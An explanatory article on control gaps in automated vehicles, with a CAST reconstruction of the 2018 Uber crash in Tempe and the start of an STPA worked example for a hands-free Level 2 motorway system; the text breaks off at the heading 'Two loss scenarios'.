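# Control gaps in automated vehicles: how crashes reveal them and how fail-safe design closes them

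## What a control gap is

Automated vehicles are cars, lorries and buses in which software does part or all of the driving. Where the software does only part of it, a human must step in when the software cannot drive safely. A control gap occurs when neither the automation nor the human or organisation assigned to control the vehicle can do so safely.

Many crashes of automated vehicles follow this pattern. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) compares three widely reported American crashes from 2016 to 2018, two of them fatal. In each, the vehicle failed at a task it should have performed, and the driver did not or could not make up for it in time. Three crashes chosen for their publicity cannot show how common the pattern is. For one of them, the researchers had little more than police statements in the press.

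In a hypothetical case, a car is keeping its lane and speed by itself on a motorway at 110 km/h as it approaches a maintenance lorry standing half across the lane. The software has classed the lorry as a roadside object, so the car keeps going. The driver, who has had nothing to do for twenty minutes, is reading a message and looks up when the lorry is two seconds, or about 60 metres, away. Full braking on a dry road takes about that distance once the brakes take effect, but a driver who needs one second to grasp the scene and reach the pedal has already used half of it. The owner's manual told the driver to watch the road at all times, so the driver was in control on paper, even though neither the driver nor the software responded in time to stop.

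### Driving as a control loop

Engineers describe driving as a control loop. A controller senses the road, judges the situation, acts on the wheel or pedals, and receives feedback on the result. A human driver sees brake lights, judges that the car ahead is getting closer, presses the brake, feels the car slow and eases off. Software follows the same loop, using cameras and radar instead of eyes. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, describe the steps for an automated system as "sense, understand, decide, act", and point out that uncertainty can arise at any step and accumulate from one to the next.

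In the lorry case, the software sensed the lorry but misjudged it. The driver failed at the sensing step, noticing the lorry too late to complete the other steps.

A partly automated car has two controllers, the driver and the automated system, working one set of brakes. Each has its own process model, the engineering term for a controller's picture of the state of what it controls. Burton and McDermid count a mismatch between the two models among the causes of system-level failure, even when no component has broken. In the example, the driver believed that the car would brake for anything in the lane, while the designers had assumed that the driver would be watching the road.

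This loop covers only part of what a driver does. The industry calls that part the "dynamic driving task", which ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, quotes as the "real-time operational and tactical functions" needed to drive in traffic. Operational functions are steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment, and tactical functions are manoeuvres such as changing lane. Choosing the destination and route is strategic and is not part of the dynamic driving task.

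### Who has which job at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The common terms for dividing up the driving task come from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that is also the source of the familiar "levels". The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the system drives everywhere). Control gaps mainly involve the three levels in the table.

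| | Who steers, accelerates and brakes | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | The system, under the driver's supervision | The driver, throughout | The driver, unprompted |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The system, in set conditions | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | The system, in set conditions | The system | The system |

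NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US vehicle safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". Level 3 is more awkward because the driver may look away but must be available to take over on request. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, the driver may also have to take over without a request after a mechanical failure unrelated to the automation. A driver who is allowed to look away must therefore still notice when something is badly wrong with the car.

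Specialists do not always keep to this division. Calvert and colleagues list the driver as monitoring at Level 3, and *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), a paper based on an expert workshop, also treats Level 3 as driving under human supervision. This is wrong under the SAE definitions, and the error matters because anyone assessing a crash has to establish what the driver's duty was before asking whether the driver could fulfil it.

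An automation level applies to the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job.

More important for control gaps, a level describes the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party is actually doing. ISO/SAE use the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. This person still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. The level therefore specifies who should act, but not whether they can.

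### Design conditions, safe stops and backups

Every system below Level 5 is designed for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. ISO/SAE give the examples of a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on controlled-access motorways and a Level 4 feature for one part of a city centre, bounded by a line on a digital map. The definition does not require the software to recognise the edge of its domain or to refuse to cross it.

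When a trip cannot safely continue, a human driver or the automated system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Reasons for needing one include a breakdown, a failure of the automation, leaving the operational design domain, and a driver who does not respond to a takeover request. At Level 4, the system must reach this condition without relying on a human driver.

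The definition leaves open whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers three cases. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road for everyone, stopping in the lane is the best that any driver, human or machine, could do. In the third case, a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best this system can do, but the car itself could still have reached the shoulder. The essay proposes separating the state a system can *attain* from the state one should *expect* given the car and the road, ignoring the automation's own weaknesses. By that distinction, the deer case is a failure of the automation, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

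The argument for the proposal is good. If "minimal risk" meant whatever the system could achieve, a system that could only stop in its lane would succeed by definition. Every Level 3 feature that stops the car when the driver ignores a request to take over would then count as Level 4. A drawback noted in the essay is that someone has to draw a line between the automation and the rest of the vehicle, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on.

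Regulators have not settled where an automated vehicle should stop. Under a proposal for guidance on the United Nations' automated driving rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, but the possible end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

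How far a vehicle can get after a fault depends on its backups. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something breaks, as a lift does when its brakes clamp on after the cable loses tension. A car at motorway speed can't reach a safe state immediately, and if the automation switches off, the car keeps moving with nobody steering. A fail-operational system keeps enough function to reach the safe state. In a car, that might mean a second power supply and a second way to control the brakes and steering, both able to work for the half-minute it takes to reach the shoulder.

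At Level 2, designers can leave the backup to the driver, which is cheap and works as long as the driver is ready, but at Level 4 there may be no driver. The workshop behind *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* brought together eleven experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. Many of them thought that current systems have too few fail-safes and no adequate backup if one part fails. This is informed opinion, since nobody at the workshop measured anything.

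### Responsibility without ability

Calvert and colleagues define a control gap as a "discrepancy" between the responsibility that others assign to a human and that human's ability to fulfil it. The gap causes harm when the vehicle reaches its limits and the driver must take over but is unable to. It can exist for years without hurting anyone because the software can handle most trips.

Not every crash reveals a control gap. The researchers caution that a human driving by hand might not have prevented the crashes they studied. If a child runs out a car's length ahead, no controller has time to act, so the crash need not indicate a mismatch between duty and ability.

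The gap is easy to miss because people use "control" to mean two things. The chapter *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) defines operational control as the ability to interact with the vehicle's control actuators, the parts that steer, brake and accelerate. (The 2020 article uses the term more strictly, for actually performing the driving actions.) Effective control also requires that the person can know what is happening, decide what to do, and do it in time. The driver in the lorry case had operational control, in the looser sense, from start to finish, with the brake pedal a few centimetres from their foot.

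An audit of operational control alone will find no control gap, because either the automation or the driver is driving at any given moment. The automation can hand the task back whether or not the driver is ready. Calvert and colleagues argue that no gap appears even at the moment of transfer, since someone is always designated as in charge. The gap becomes visible only when one asks what each party was capable of. They address this question using meaningful human control, the condition in which a system responds to relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to people able to understand and answer for it.

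The driver in the example broke the rules, and a court might well look no further. The concept of a control gap helps find what to change, which is a separate task from assigning blame. Calvert and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who only monitor an automated system lose track of the situation and react more slowly, and they attribute this more to how human attention works than to choice. If they are right, a stricter instruction in the manual will do little to help the next driver.

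Gaps open at five points:

1. The system runs outside the conditions for which its makers designed it.
2. The driver is not watching the road when the design depends on it.
3. The handover comes too late for the driver to understand the scene and act.
4. The vehicle cannot stop safely when nobody takes over.
5. A remote human, who answers a driverless vehicle's questions or suggests a path from elsewhere, makes a mistake.

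A single crash can involve more than one of them. If the lorry in the example had stood on a type of road the system was never meant for, the first two would both apply, and fixing either might have prevented the crash.

### Companies and regulators as controllers

The manufacturer also controls the vehicle, along with the people in and around it. It decides where a feature will switch on, how the feature checks the driver's attention and what happens when nobody responds. It receives feedback through crash reports and vehicle data and acts by changing the software, which makes this a control loop that runs over months. Burton and McDermid place two further layers, management and regulation, above the technical and human one, and argue that each layer can add to the risk or reduce it. A regulator that allows deployment on poor evidence has failed at judging, much as the software did with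 the lorry.

Calvert and colleagues found that the manufacturers in their three cases understood the limits of their systems well, since they had published them. The manufacturers then used those published limits to disclaim responsibility for the results. This left the duty to the driver, who knew less about the system and was poorly placed to carry out that duty.

In the United States, two federal bodies matter most after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates selected crashes, determines the probable cause and issues non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls, which it can order if a manufacturer refuses to act. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles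 meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve new models before sale. In Europe, an approval authority examines the vehicle type before sale, and Calvert and colleagues suggest that this authority may share responsibility for a system it has approved.

International rules are starting to put some of these duties on the companies. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety-relevant data. The automation must drive at least as well as a competent human. But the framework does not cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it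 leaves out Level 2, where the driver must watch the road at all times.

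## Reconstructing a crash as a failure of control

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The employee's phone was streaming a television programme, and she was looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact.

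That account is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the car failed to brake or why nobody had noticed the operator's habits earlier. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a procedure for answering such questions. It is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that the American engineer Nancy Leveson published in 2004. In STAMP, an accident happens because the people, organisations and machines in charge of a process failed to keep it within safe limits, not because one link broke in a chain of events, as in older models. This can happen even when every part works as designed.

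Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a guide written for a British motoring research charity, the RAC Foundation, describes the STAMP view as a hierarchy. Each level sets limits on the level below and needs feedback to know whether they hold. CAST looks for the places where the limits or the feedback failed, in six steps:

1. Gather the evidence and build a timeline.
2. Name the loss, and the hazard that led to it.
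3. Draw the control structure, the diagram of who or what controls whom, through which commands and with what feedback.
4. For each controller, record its responsibility, the feedback it had, its process model, and why its action made sense to it at the time.
5. Look for flaws that span several controllers.
6. Write recommendations.

The last question in step 4 does most to separate CAST from a hunt for mistakes. Few people set out to cause a crash, so if an action looks senseless, the analyst has probably not yet found out what the person knew or was trying to do. For software, the question is what its designers assumed. (STPA, the companion method, looks for hazards before anything has happened.)

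### The timeline

The evidence about the Tempe crash comes mainly from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), report HAR-19/03. Investigators had the car's sensor log, video of the operator, records from the streaming service, company documents and interviews.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber meant the system to become driverless (Level 4) on routes it had mapped in advance. While the system was still under development, the operator had the same duty as a driver at Level 2. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

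| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg, and the path it predicted | The car and the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not on the car's path | Radar detects her about 107 m ahead; the car is doing 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | The car leaves a bend, 74 m from the point of impact |
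| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | No change | The operator looks up |
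| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator turns the wheel at 63 km/h |
| 0.7 after | | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to respond, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions on an object's class and past positions, and discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that she might want to cross, because she was away from a crossing, and it could have predicted her path only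 by tracking her continuously.

The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that the delay guarded against false alarms, which could make the car brake violently without need. After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

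Removing the one-second delay would probably not have saved Herzberg. Braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum at the permitted rate of increase, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The software had already tracked her for 4.4 seconds without predicting that her path would cross the car's.

### The loss, the hazard and the control structure

The loss is the death of a road user. In this method, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to the loss. Here the hazard can be stated as *the test car is closing on a person entering its path, and nothing is slowing it down*. "A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing" would describe something nobody at Uber could control, and "the operator is distracted" would assume a cause before the analysis began. Reversing the hazard gives the limit that someone had to enforce: the car must slow for anyone entering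 its path, however the software classifies them and wherever the operator is looking.

Working upwards from the brakes, the control structure contains these controllers:

- **The automated driving system** steered, accelerated and braked, with feedback from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
- **Volvo's emergency braking**, fitted at the factory, could warn the driver and brake by itself. Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving.
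- **The operator** could take over at any moment by steering, braking or pressing a knob. Her feedback came through the windscreen, a tablet on the dashboard and audible alarms.
- **Uber's managers** hired and trained operators, set the rules, decided how many people sat in each car and put the software on the road. They could learn what was happening from video and incident reports.
- **Arizona and NHTSA** could set conditions for testing, but had almost no feedback on how Uber tested.
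- **The city of Tempe** controlled the layout of the road and its signs.

The diagram shows three controllers able to brake the car: the operator and two automated systems. Uber had switched off one of the systems and programmed the other to leave the first second of an emergency to the operator.

### What each controller knew

Uber told its operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and note unusual events on the tablet. The operator's process model, her picture of what the car was doing, has to be inferred. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no interaction.

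She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened. About four minutes later, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. Someone with that experience could well come to expect the car to alert her whenever she needed to take over, but in the crash the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

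The NTSB attributes her inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. This explains part of it, but she also deliberately broke a rule she had been taught when she started a television programme before the drive. Research on lapses of attention is a weaker guide to deliberate violations. Complacency is also harder to explain if the system failed often. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites press reports that in the three weeks before the crash Uber's cars needed an intervention every one to three miles. If those figures are right, operators had plenty of evidence that the software was unreliable, though they may have trusted the alarms more than the driving.

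Uber's managers had reasons for each decision. They disabled Volvo's braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. In autumn 2017 they cut the crew from two people to one. Until then, a second employee had sat beside the driver and noted events on a laptop. Uber thought a new tablet made that task simple enough for the driver to do alone, and the smaller crew let the company put more cars on the road.

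Both decisions relied on an attentive operator, but the managers knew little about how attentive their operators were. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She spent 34 percent of the trip's driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, behavior that a single spot check might have caught.

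Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, covered the role. Macrae also cites reports that staff could not halt testing when they saw a danger and that serious near misses went unreviewed for days. A few days before the crash, one manager urged colleagues to "not drive the cars more than is necessary". These details come from journalists' sources inside the company, so they are weaker evidence than the sensor log.

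Arizona required very little of companies testing automated cars. An order that the governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that, among other things, the car could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies with a person in the car only had to obey existing law. The state's process model seems to have been that a human in the driver's seat made a test safe. At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. The NTSB had counted 16 submissions by the time of its report, while 62 developers held permits to test in California.

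### Flaws that span controllers

Step 5 compares the controllers, which the earlier steps examined separately. At Tempe, the comparison shows that nearly every layer had the same backup, the human operator. The braking delay, the decision to switch off Volvo's system and Arizona's rules all depended on her acting. Then Uber removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking at a phone. Each decision was defensible as long as the other safeguards worked, but nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect.

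Another flaw was that knowledge held elsewhere in Uber did not reach the engineers who wrote the prediction rules. Trainers knew that people cross roads away from crossings, and they drilled operators with motorised dummies that did so. Operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the engineers' software made no allowance for people crossing away from crossings.

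| Controller | What it should have controlled | What it lacked | What would have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | The car's distance from anyone entering its path | A continuous track of Herzberg; rules that let it brake hard to soften an impact | Keeping past positions when the class changes; braking at once, even if only to reduce speed |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Last-moment braking | Permission to act | Separate radar frequencies and a rule for which braking command wins |
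| Operator | The car, whenever the software went wrong | Attention to the road; a useful warning; a colleague | Live monitoring of her gaze, an immediate alert and a second operator |
| Uber's managers | The combined risk of the test programme | A safety manager, risk assessment and routine checks on operators | A safety management system with authority over testing |
| Arizona | Who may test, and with what safeguards | Any account of Uber's safeguards | Expert review of a safety plan before testing starts |
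| NHTSA | A national minimum for road tests | Compulsory reports and a way to judge them | Compulsory self-assessments, which the agency evaluates |
| City of Tempe | Where people are led to cross | A central reservation that matched its signs | Removing the brick path that led to the road |

As background to the last row, the central reservation where Herzberg crossed had an X-shaped area of brick that looked like a footpath, with signs telling people not to cross there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

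### Recommendations that change control

A useful recommendation names a controller and changes what it can do or what information it receives. Reminding operators not to use their phones would change neither. Uber already had a rule against it, and in the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking that rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

Uber's changes after the crash were of the more useful kind. The company kept Volvo's automatic braking active, removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. The software also began keeping an object's past positions and allowing for people crossing anywhere. Uber put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. When testing resumed in December 2018,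 the cars kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

Uber then simulated the crash with its newer software. In the simulation, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other unusual pedestrians.

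Changes outside the company came more slowly. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a safety plan from every developer and have experts review it before granting a permit. In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, the agency found that the state still had no such process.

### Why "the operator was distracted" is true and incomplete

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its failure to deal with complacency, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Strong evidence supports the finding about the operator, who had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and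 four seconds to notice her and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

A second safeguard, Volvo's own warning and braking system, would probably have been enough as well. Volvo simulated how it would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which biases the result in the system's favour, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, rebuilt the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car also stopped in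 time or slowed considerably there.

The distraction may have been necessary for the crash, but it was not sufficient. Although the operator is the easiest part of the system to blame, a more careful one would still have been supervising a car that could not predict Herzberg's path and had its factory braking switched off. The next pedestrian's safety would still have depended on one person staying alert through hours of having nothing to do, and the operator is probably the hardest part of the system to make reliable.

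### What other methods find in the same crash

Stanton applied eight methods, including CAST, to the Tempe crash, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The study relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report, and some details have since proved wrong.

One of the eight is the bow-tie, a diagram with a dangerous event in the middle, threats and the barriers against them on the left, and consequences and the means of recovery on the right. Stanton puts "failure to detect pedestrian" at the centre. The threats include Herzberg's intoxication, the disabled Volvo system and the operator's phone, each with a barrier that failed. The diagram is quick to read and good for spotting a missing barrier, but Stanton notes that it doesn't show how risk factors interact or cover policy and regulation. Leaving out interactions is a serious omission at Tempe, because several of the barriers depended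 on the same person.

HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme) comes from aviation and sorts failures into fixed categories at four levels, from unsafe acts up to the organisation. The streaming falls under "routine violations" and Volvo's disabled braking under "technological environment". The analysis also shows that Uber gave one person too many tasks, which the simple account leaves out. Fixed categories make it easy to compare hundreds of crashes. The original version stops at the company, though, so it doesn't cover Arizona.

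Stanton prefers AcciMap, which charts decisions and events at every level, from international standards down to the road surface, and links them with arrows. Its map of the Tempe crash goes back to a dispute in California, where regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not obtain permits. Arizona's governor then invited Uber to test in his state. CAST can cover the same levels, but Stanton rates it as slower, more complex and more dependent on experts.

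The ratings deserve some caution because they are the judgments of three human factors specialists, Stanton and two colleagues, and nobody tested whether investigators using one method produced better recommendations than those using another. One of the four sets of criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and Stanton concedes that its high score there is perhaps "no surprise". Stanton also acknowledges that AcciMap highlights decisions without showing what influenced them. That is a weakness for finding control gaps, which often begin with a mistaken belief. AcciMap suits an agency that must process many crashes with little training, but CAST's extra work seems worthwhile when the aim is to decide what to change after a single serious crash.

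Macrae instead coded 48 public reports on the crash and grouped the patterns under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what the company knew and failed to learn) and cultural. The last two cover material that a control diagram can easily miss. One pattern is "learning lag", in which a company tests faster than it can review what its tests reveal. Another is the pursuit of a public number, in this case the miles driven by software, which reportedly influenced the move to a single operator. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one crash. It works well as a checklist for step 5 of CAST, which requires the analyst to look for flaws across controllers but does not specify what kind.

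### Three objections to CAST

Critics can fairly say that CAST's results depend on the analyst. Stanton gives CAST no rating for reliability or validity but rates fault trees, an older engineering method, high on both. For example, the study's own CAST analysis concludes that the failures at Tempe mainly involved control and much less feedback. The fuller record suggests otherwise. The software did not alert the operator to the emergency until the delay was over, supervisors did not watch the video, and Arizona did not ask for a safety plan. Stanton also describes the road as unlit and says that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride, but the NTSB later found working street lamps and a technical conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems.

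Much of this difference comes from the available evidence, which would have limited any method. Still, nothing in CAST showed that the analysis was incomplete. An analyst can reduce the problem by citing a source for every entry, marking which entries are inferences, and asking a colleague to draw the control structure separately before they compare versions. Where the versions differ, the evidence is usually limited. These precautions do not show that two teams would reach the same findings.

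Hindsight can distort any investigation, because every missing safeguard looks obvious once someone has died. Investigators using CAST try to counter this by asking why each action made sense at the time. A stricter check is to ask what each controller already knew on the day before the crash. Two of the findings against Uber hold up well under that check, because the company knew that pedestrians crossed roads away from crossings and that operators used their phones. The city, however, had little reason to see the brick path as a hazard, because the ten-year record for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. The path belongs in the table as something worth changing, but it is weak grounds for criticising the people who built it.

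A table with seven controllers is useful for preventing crashes as long as each row lists one controller and one change. The remaining objection is that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody accepts it, since CAST does not rank its findings and a company could use the table to blame everyone else. But CAST, like an NTSB investigation, is not meant to assign blame. That is left to the courts, and the criminal case at Tempe was against the operator alone.

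But the lack of ranking is a shortcoming, because nobody can fix seven things at once. An analyst can add a ranking by asking which single change would probably have prevented the death. At Tempe, the evidence suggests that an attentive operator or working Volvo brakes would probably have done so, as would better prediction software, according to Uber's own simulation. Uber's managers controlled the brakes, the software and much of what might have kept the operator attentive, so they rank first, even though the operator was the last person who could have stopped the car.

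## Finding control gaps before a crash

The investigators at Tempe could work backwards from a death. A team designing a new car has no crash to start from, so it has to ask which commands could lead to one. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for doing this. It shares its accident model and its control structure diagram with CAST, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out its four steps in a handbook for engineers:

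1. Define the losses, the hazards and the constraints that would prevent them.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect.

A team can begin with a rough diagram before any design exists and repeat the steps as the design becomes more detailed. Starting early is cheaper. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 report on aircraft, which estimated that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions are made during the concept stage.

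This section uses a generic hands-free Level 2 system for motorways as its example. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road. The car is doing 110 km/h, and another car has broken down in its lane. The figures are illustrative, and a real team would replace them with measurements. A later section covers crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

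A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The two losses here are death or injury (L-1) and damage to vehicles (L-2).

As in CAST, a hazard is a state of the whole system, which rules out both the broken-down car and a distracted driver. It need only lead to a loss when the surroundings are bad enough. The example has three:

- H-1: The car no longer has room to stop before an object in its path or steer around it (L-1, L-2).
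- H-2: The car brakes hard with nothing in its path (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The car leaves its lane without the driver intending it (L-1, L-2).

The codes let a reader trace every later result back to a loss. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in the hazard descriptions, because the hazards should define what "unsafe" means.

Reversing H-1 gives the constraint that the car must always keep enough room to stop or steer around anything in its path. A second kind of constraint covers what the car must do if the hazard occurs anyway. If it has run out of room, it must lose as much speed as possible before the impact. Uber's software at Tempe had no such rule. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as a better radar, because choosing a solution this early could rule out a better one.

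### The control structure

The brakes, steering and motor are at the bottom of the diagram. Four controllers act on them or on each other:

- The driver steers, brakes, accelerates, and switches the hands-free system on and off. Feedback comes from the view ahead, the car's movement, and the display and chimes on the dashboard.
- Lane and speed control steers, accelerates and brakes, at no more than 4 m/s², about half of full braking. It receives data from a camera, a radar and the wheel-speed sensors.
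- Emergency braking warns the driver of an imminent collision and can apply the brakes fully. It uses the same camera and radar.
- Driver monitoring alerts a driver who looks away. If the driver does not respond, it orders lane and speed control to slow the car. Its feedback comes from a camera facing the driver.

The manufacturer is above all four and decides where the system will switch on, how hard it may brake and how long the driver may look away. It learns the results from vehicle data. The regulator, one level higher, sets rules and can order a recall, but depends largely on crash reports for feedback.

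Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow means only that a path exists, not that the message arrives or that anyone obeys it.

Drawing the diagram can expose flaws before the analysis begins. In this diagram, no arrow carries information about the road ahead to driver monitoring, so the driver gets the same grace period of a few seconds on an empty road as when approaching a stopped car. The diagram also shows no signal to the driver when lane and speed control detects an object and then discards the detection.

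Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, offer a useful check for cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. For each driving task, they record who does it, who monitors it, and who could spot a developing danger and act. In their Level 2 example, the system steers, the system and the driver both monitor the steering, and the driver alone is responsible for safety. When they worked through three driver-assistance features, they found that their task list, which came from research on manual driving, was missing some tasks, including deciding when to use the automation and monitoring it. The driver of the hands-free car has to do both, so both belong in the analysis.

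### Unsafe control actions

Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

1. It is missing when the situation calls for it.
2. It is wrong for the situation, or has the wrong strength or direction.
3. It comes too early, too late or out of order.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long, which applies only to continuous actions such as braking.

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because whether braking is safe depends on what is on the road. It must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's estimate of them. For example, an entry can say that the controller "does not brake when a stopped car is in the lane". Adding "because it classifies the lane as clear" would introduce a cause, which belongs in step 4.

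| | Controller and command | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Lane and speed control: brake | Missing | Does not brake when a stopped vehicle is in the lane ahead | H-1 |
| U2 | Lane and speed control: accelerate | Wrong | Accelerates when the vehicle in front moves aside and a stopped one is beyond it | H-1 |
| U3 | Emergency braking: brake | Badly timed | Starts full braking less than 60 m from a stopped vehicle at 110 km/h | H-1 |
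| U4 | Emergency braking: brake | Wrong | Brakes fully when the lane is clear and another car is close behind | H-2 |
| U5 | Emergency braking: brake | Wrong duration | Releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the stopped vehicle | H-1 |
| U6 | Driver monitoring: alert | Missing | Gives no alert when the driver is looking away and a stopped vehicle is ahead | H-1 |
| U7 | Driver monitoring: order a slowdown | Badly timed | Orders the slowdown when the car no longer has room to stop | H-1 |
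| U8 | Driver: brake | Missing | Does not brake when a stopped vehicle is ahead and the system is not slowing the car | H-1 |
| U9 | Driver: switch off | Wrong | Switches the system off in a bend with no hand on the wheel | H-3 |

This is part of a longer list. The four controllers have 12 commands in total, with four types each, so there are 48 combinations to consider. Some don't apply (switching off has no duration), and the analyst should write down why.

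U1 stays on the list even though emergency braking should step in. Leveson and Thomas reject deleting an entry because a safeguard exists, since STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work when needed, as happened at Tempe. U8 stays for the same reason, and including it is not a judgment on the driver.

### Two loss scenarios

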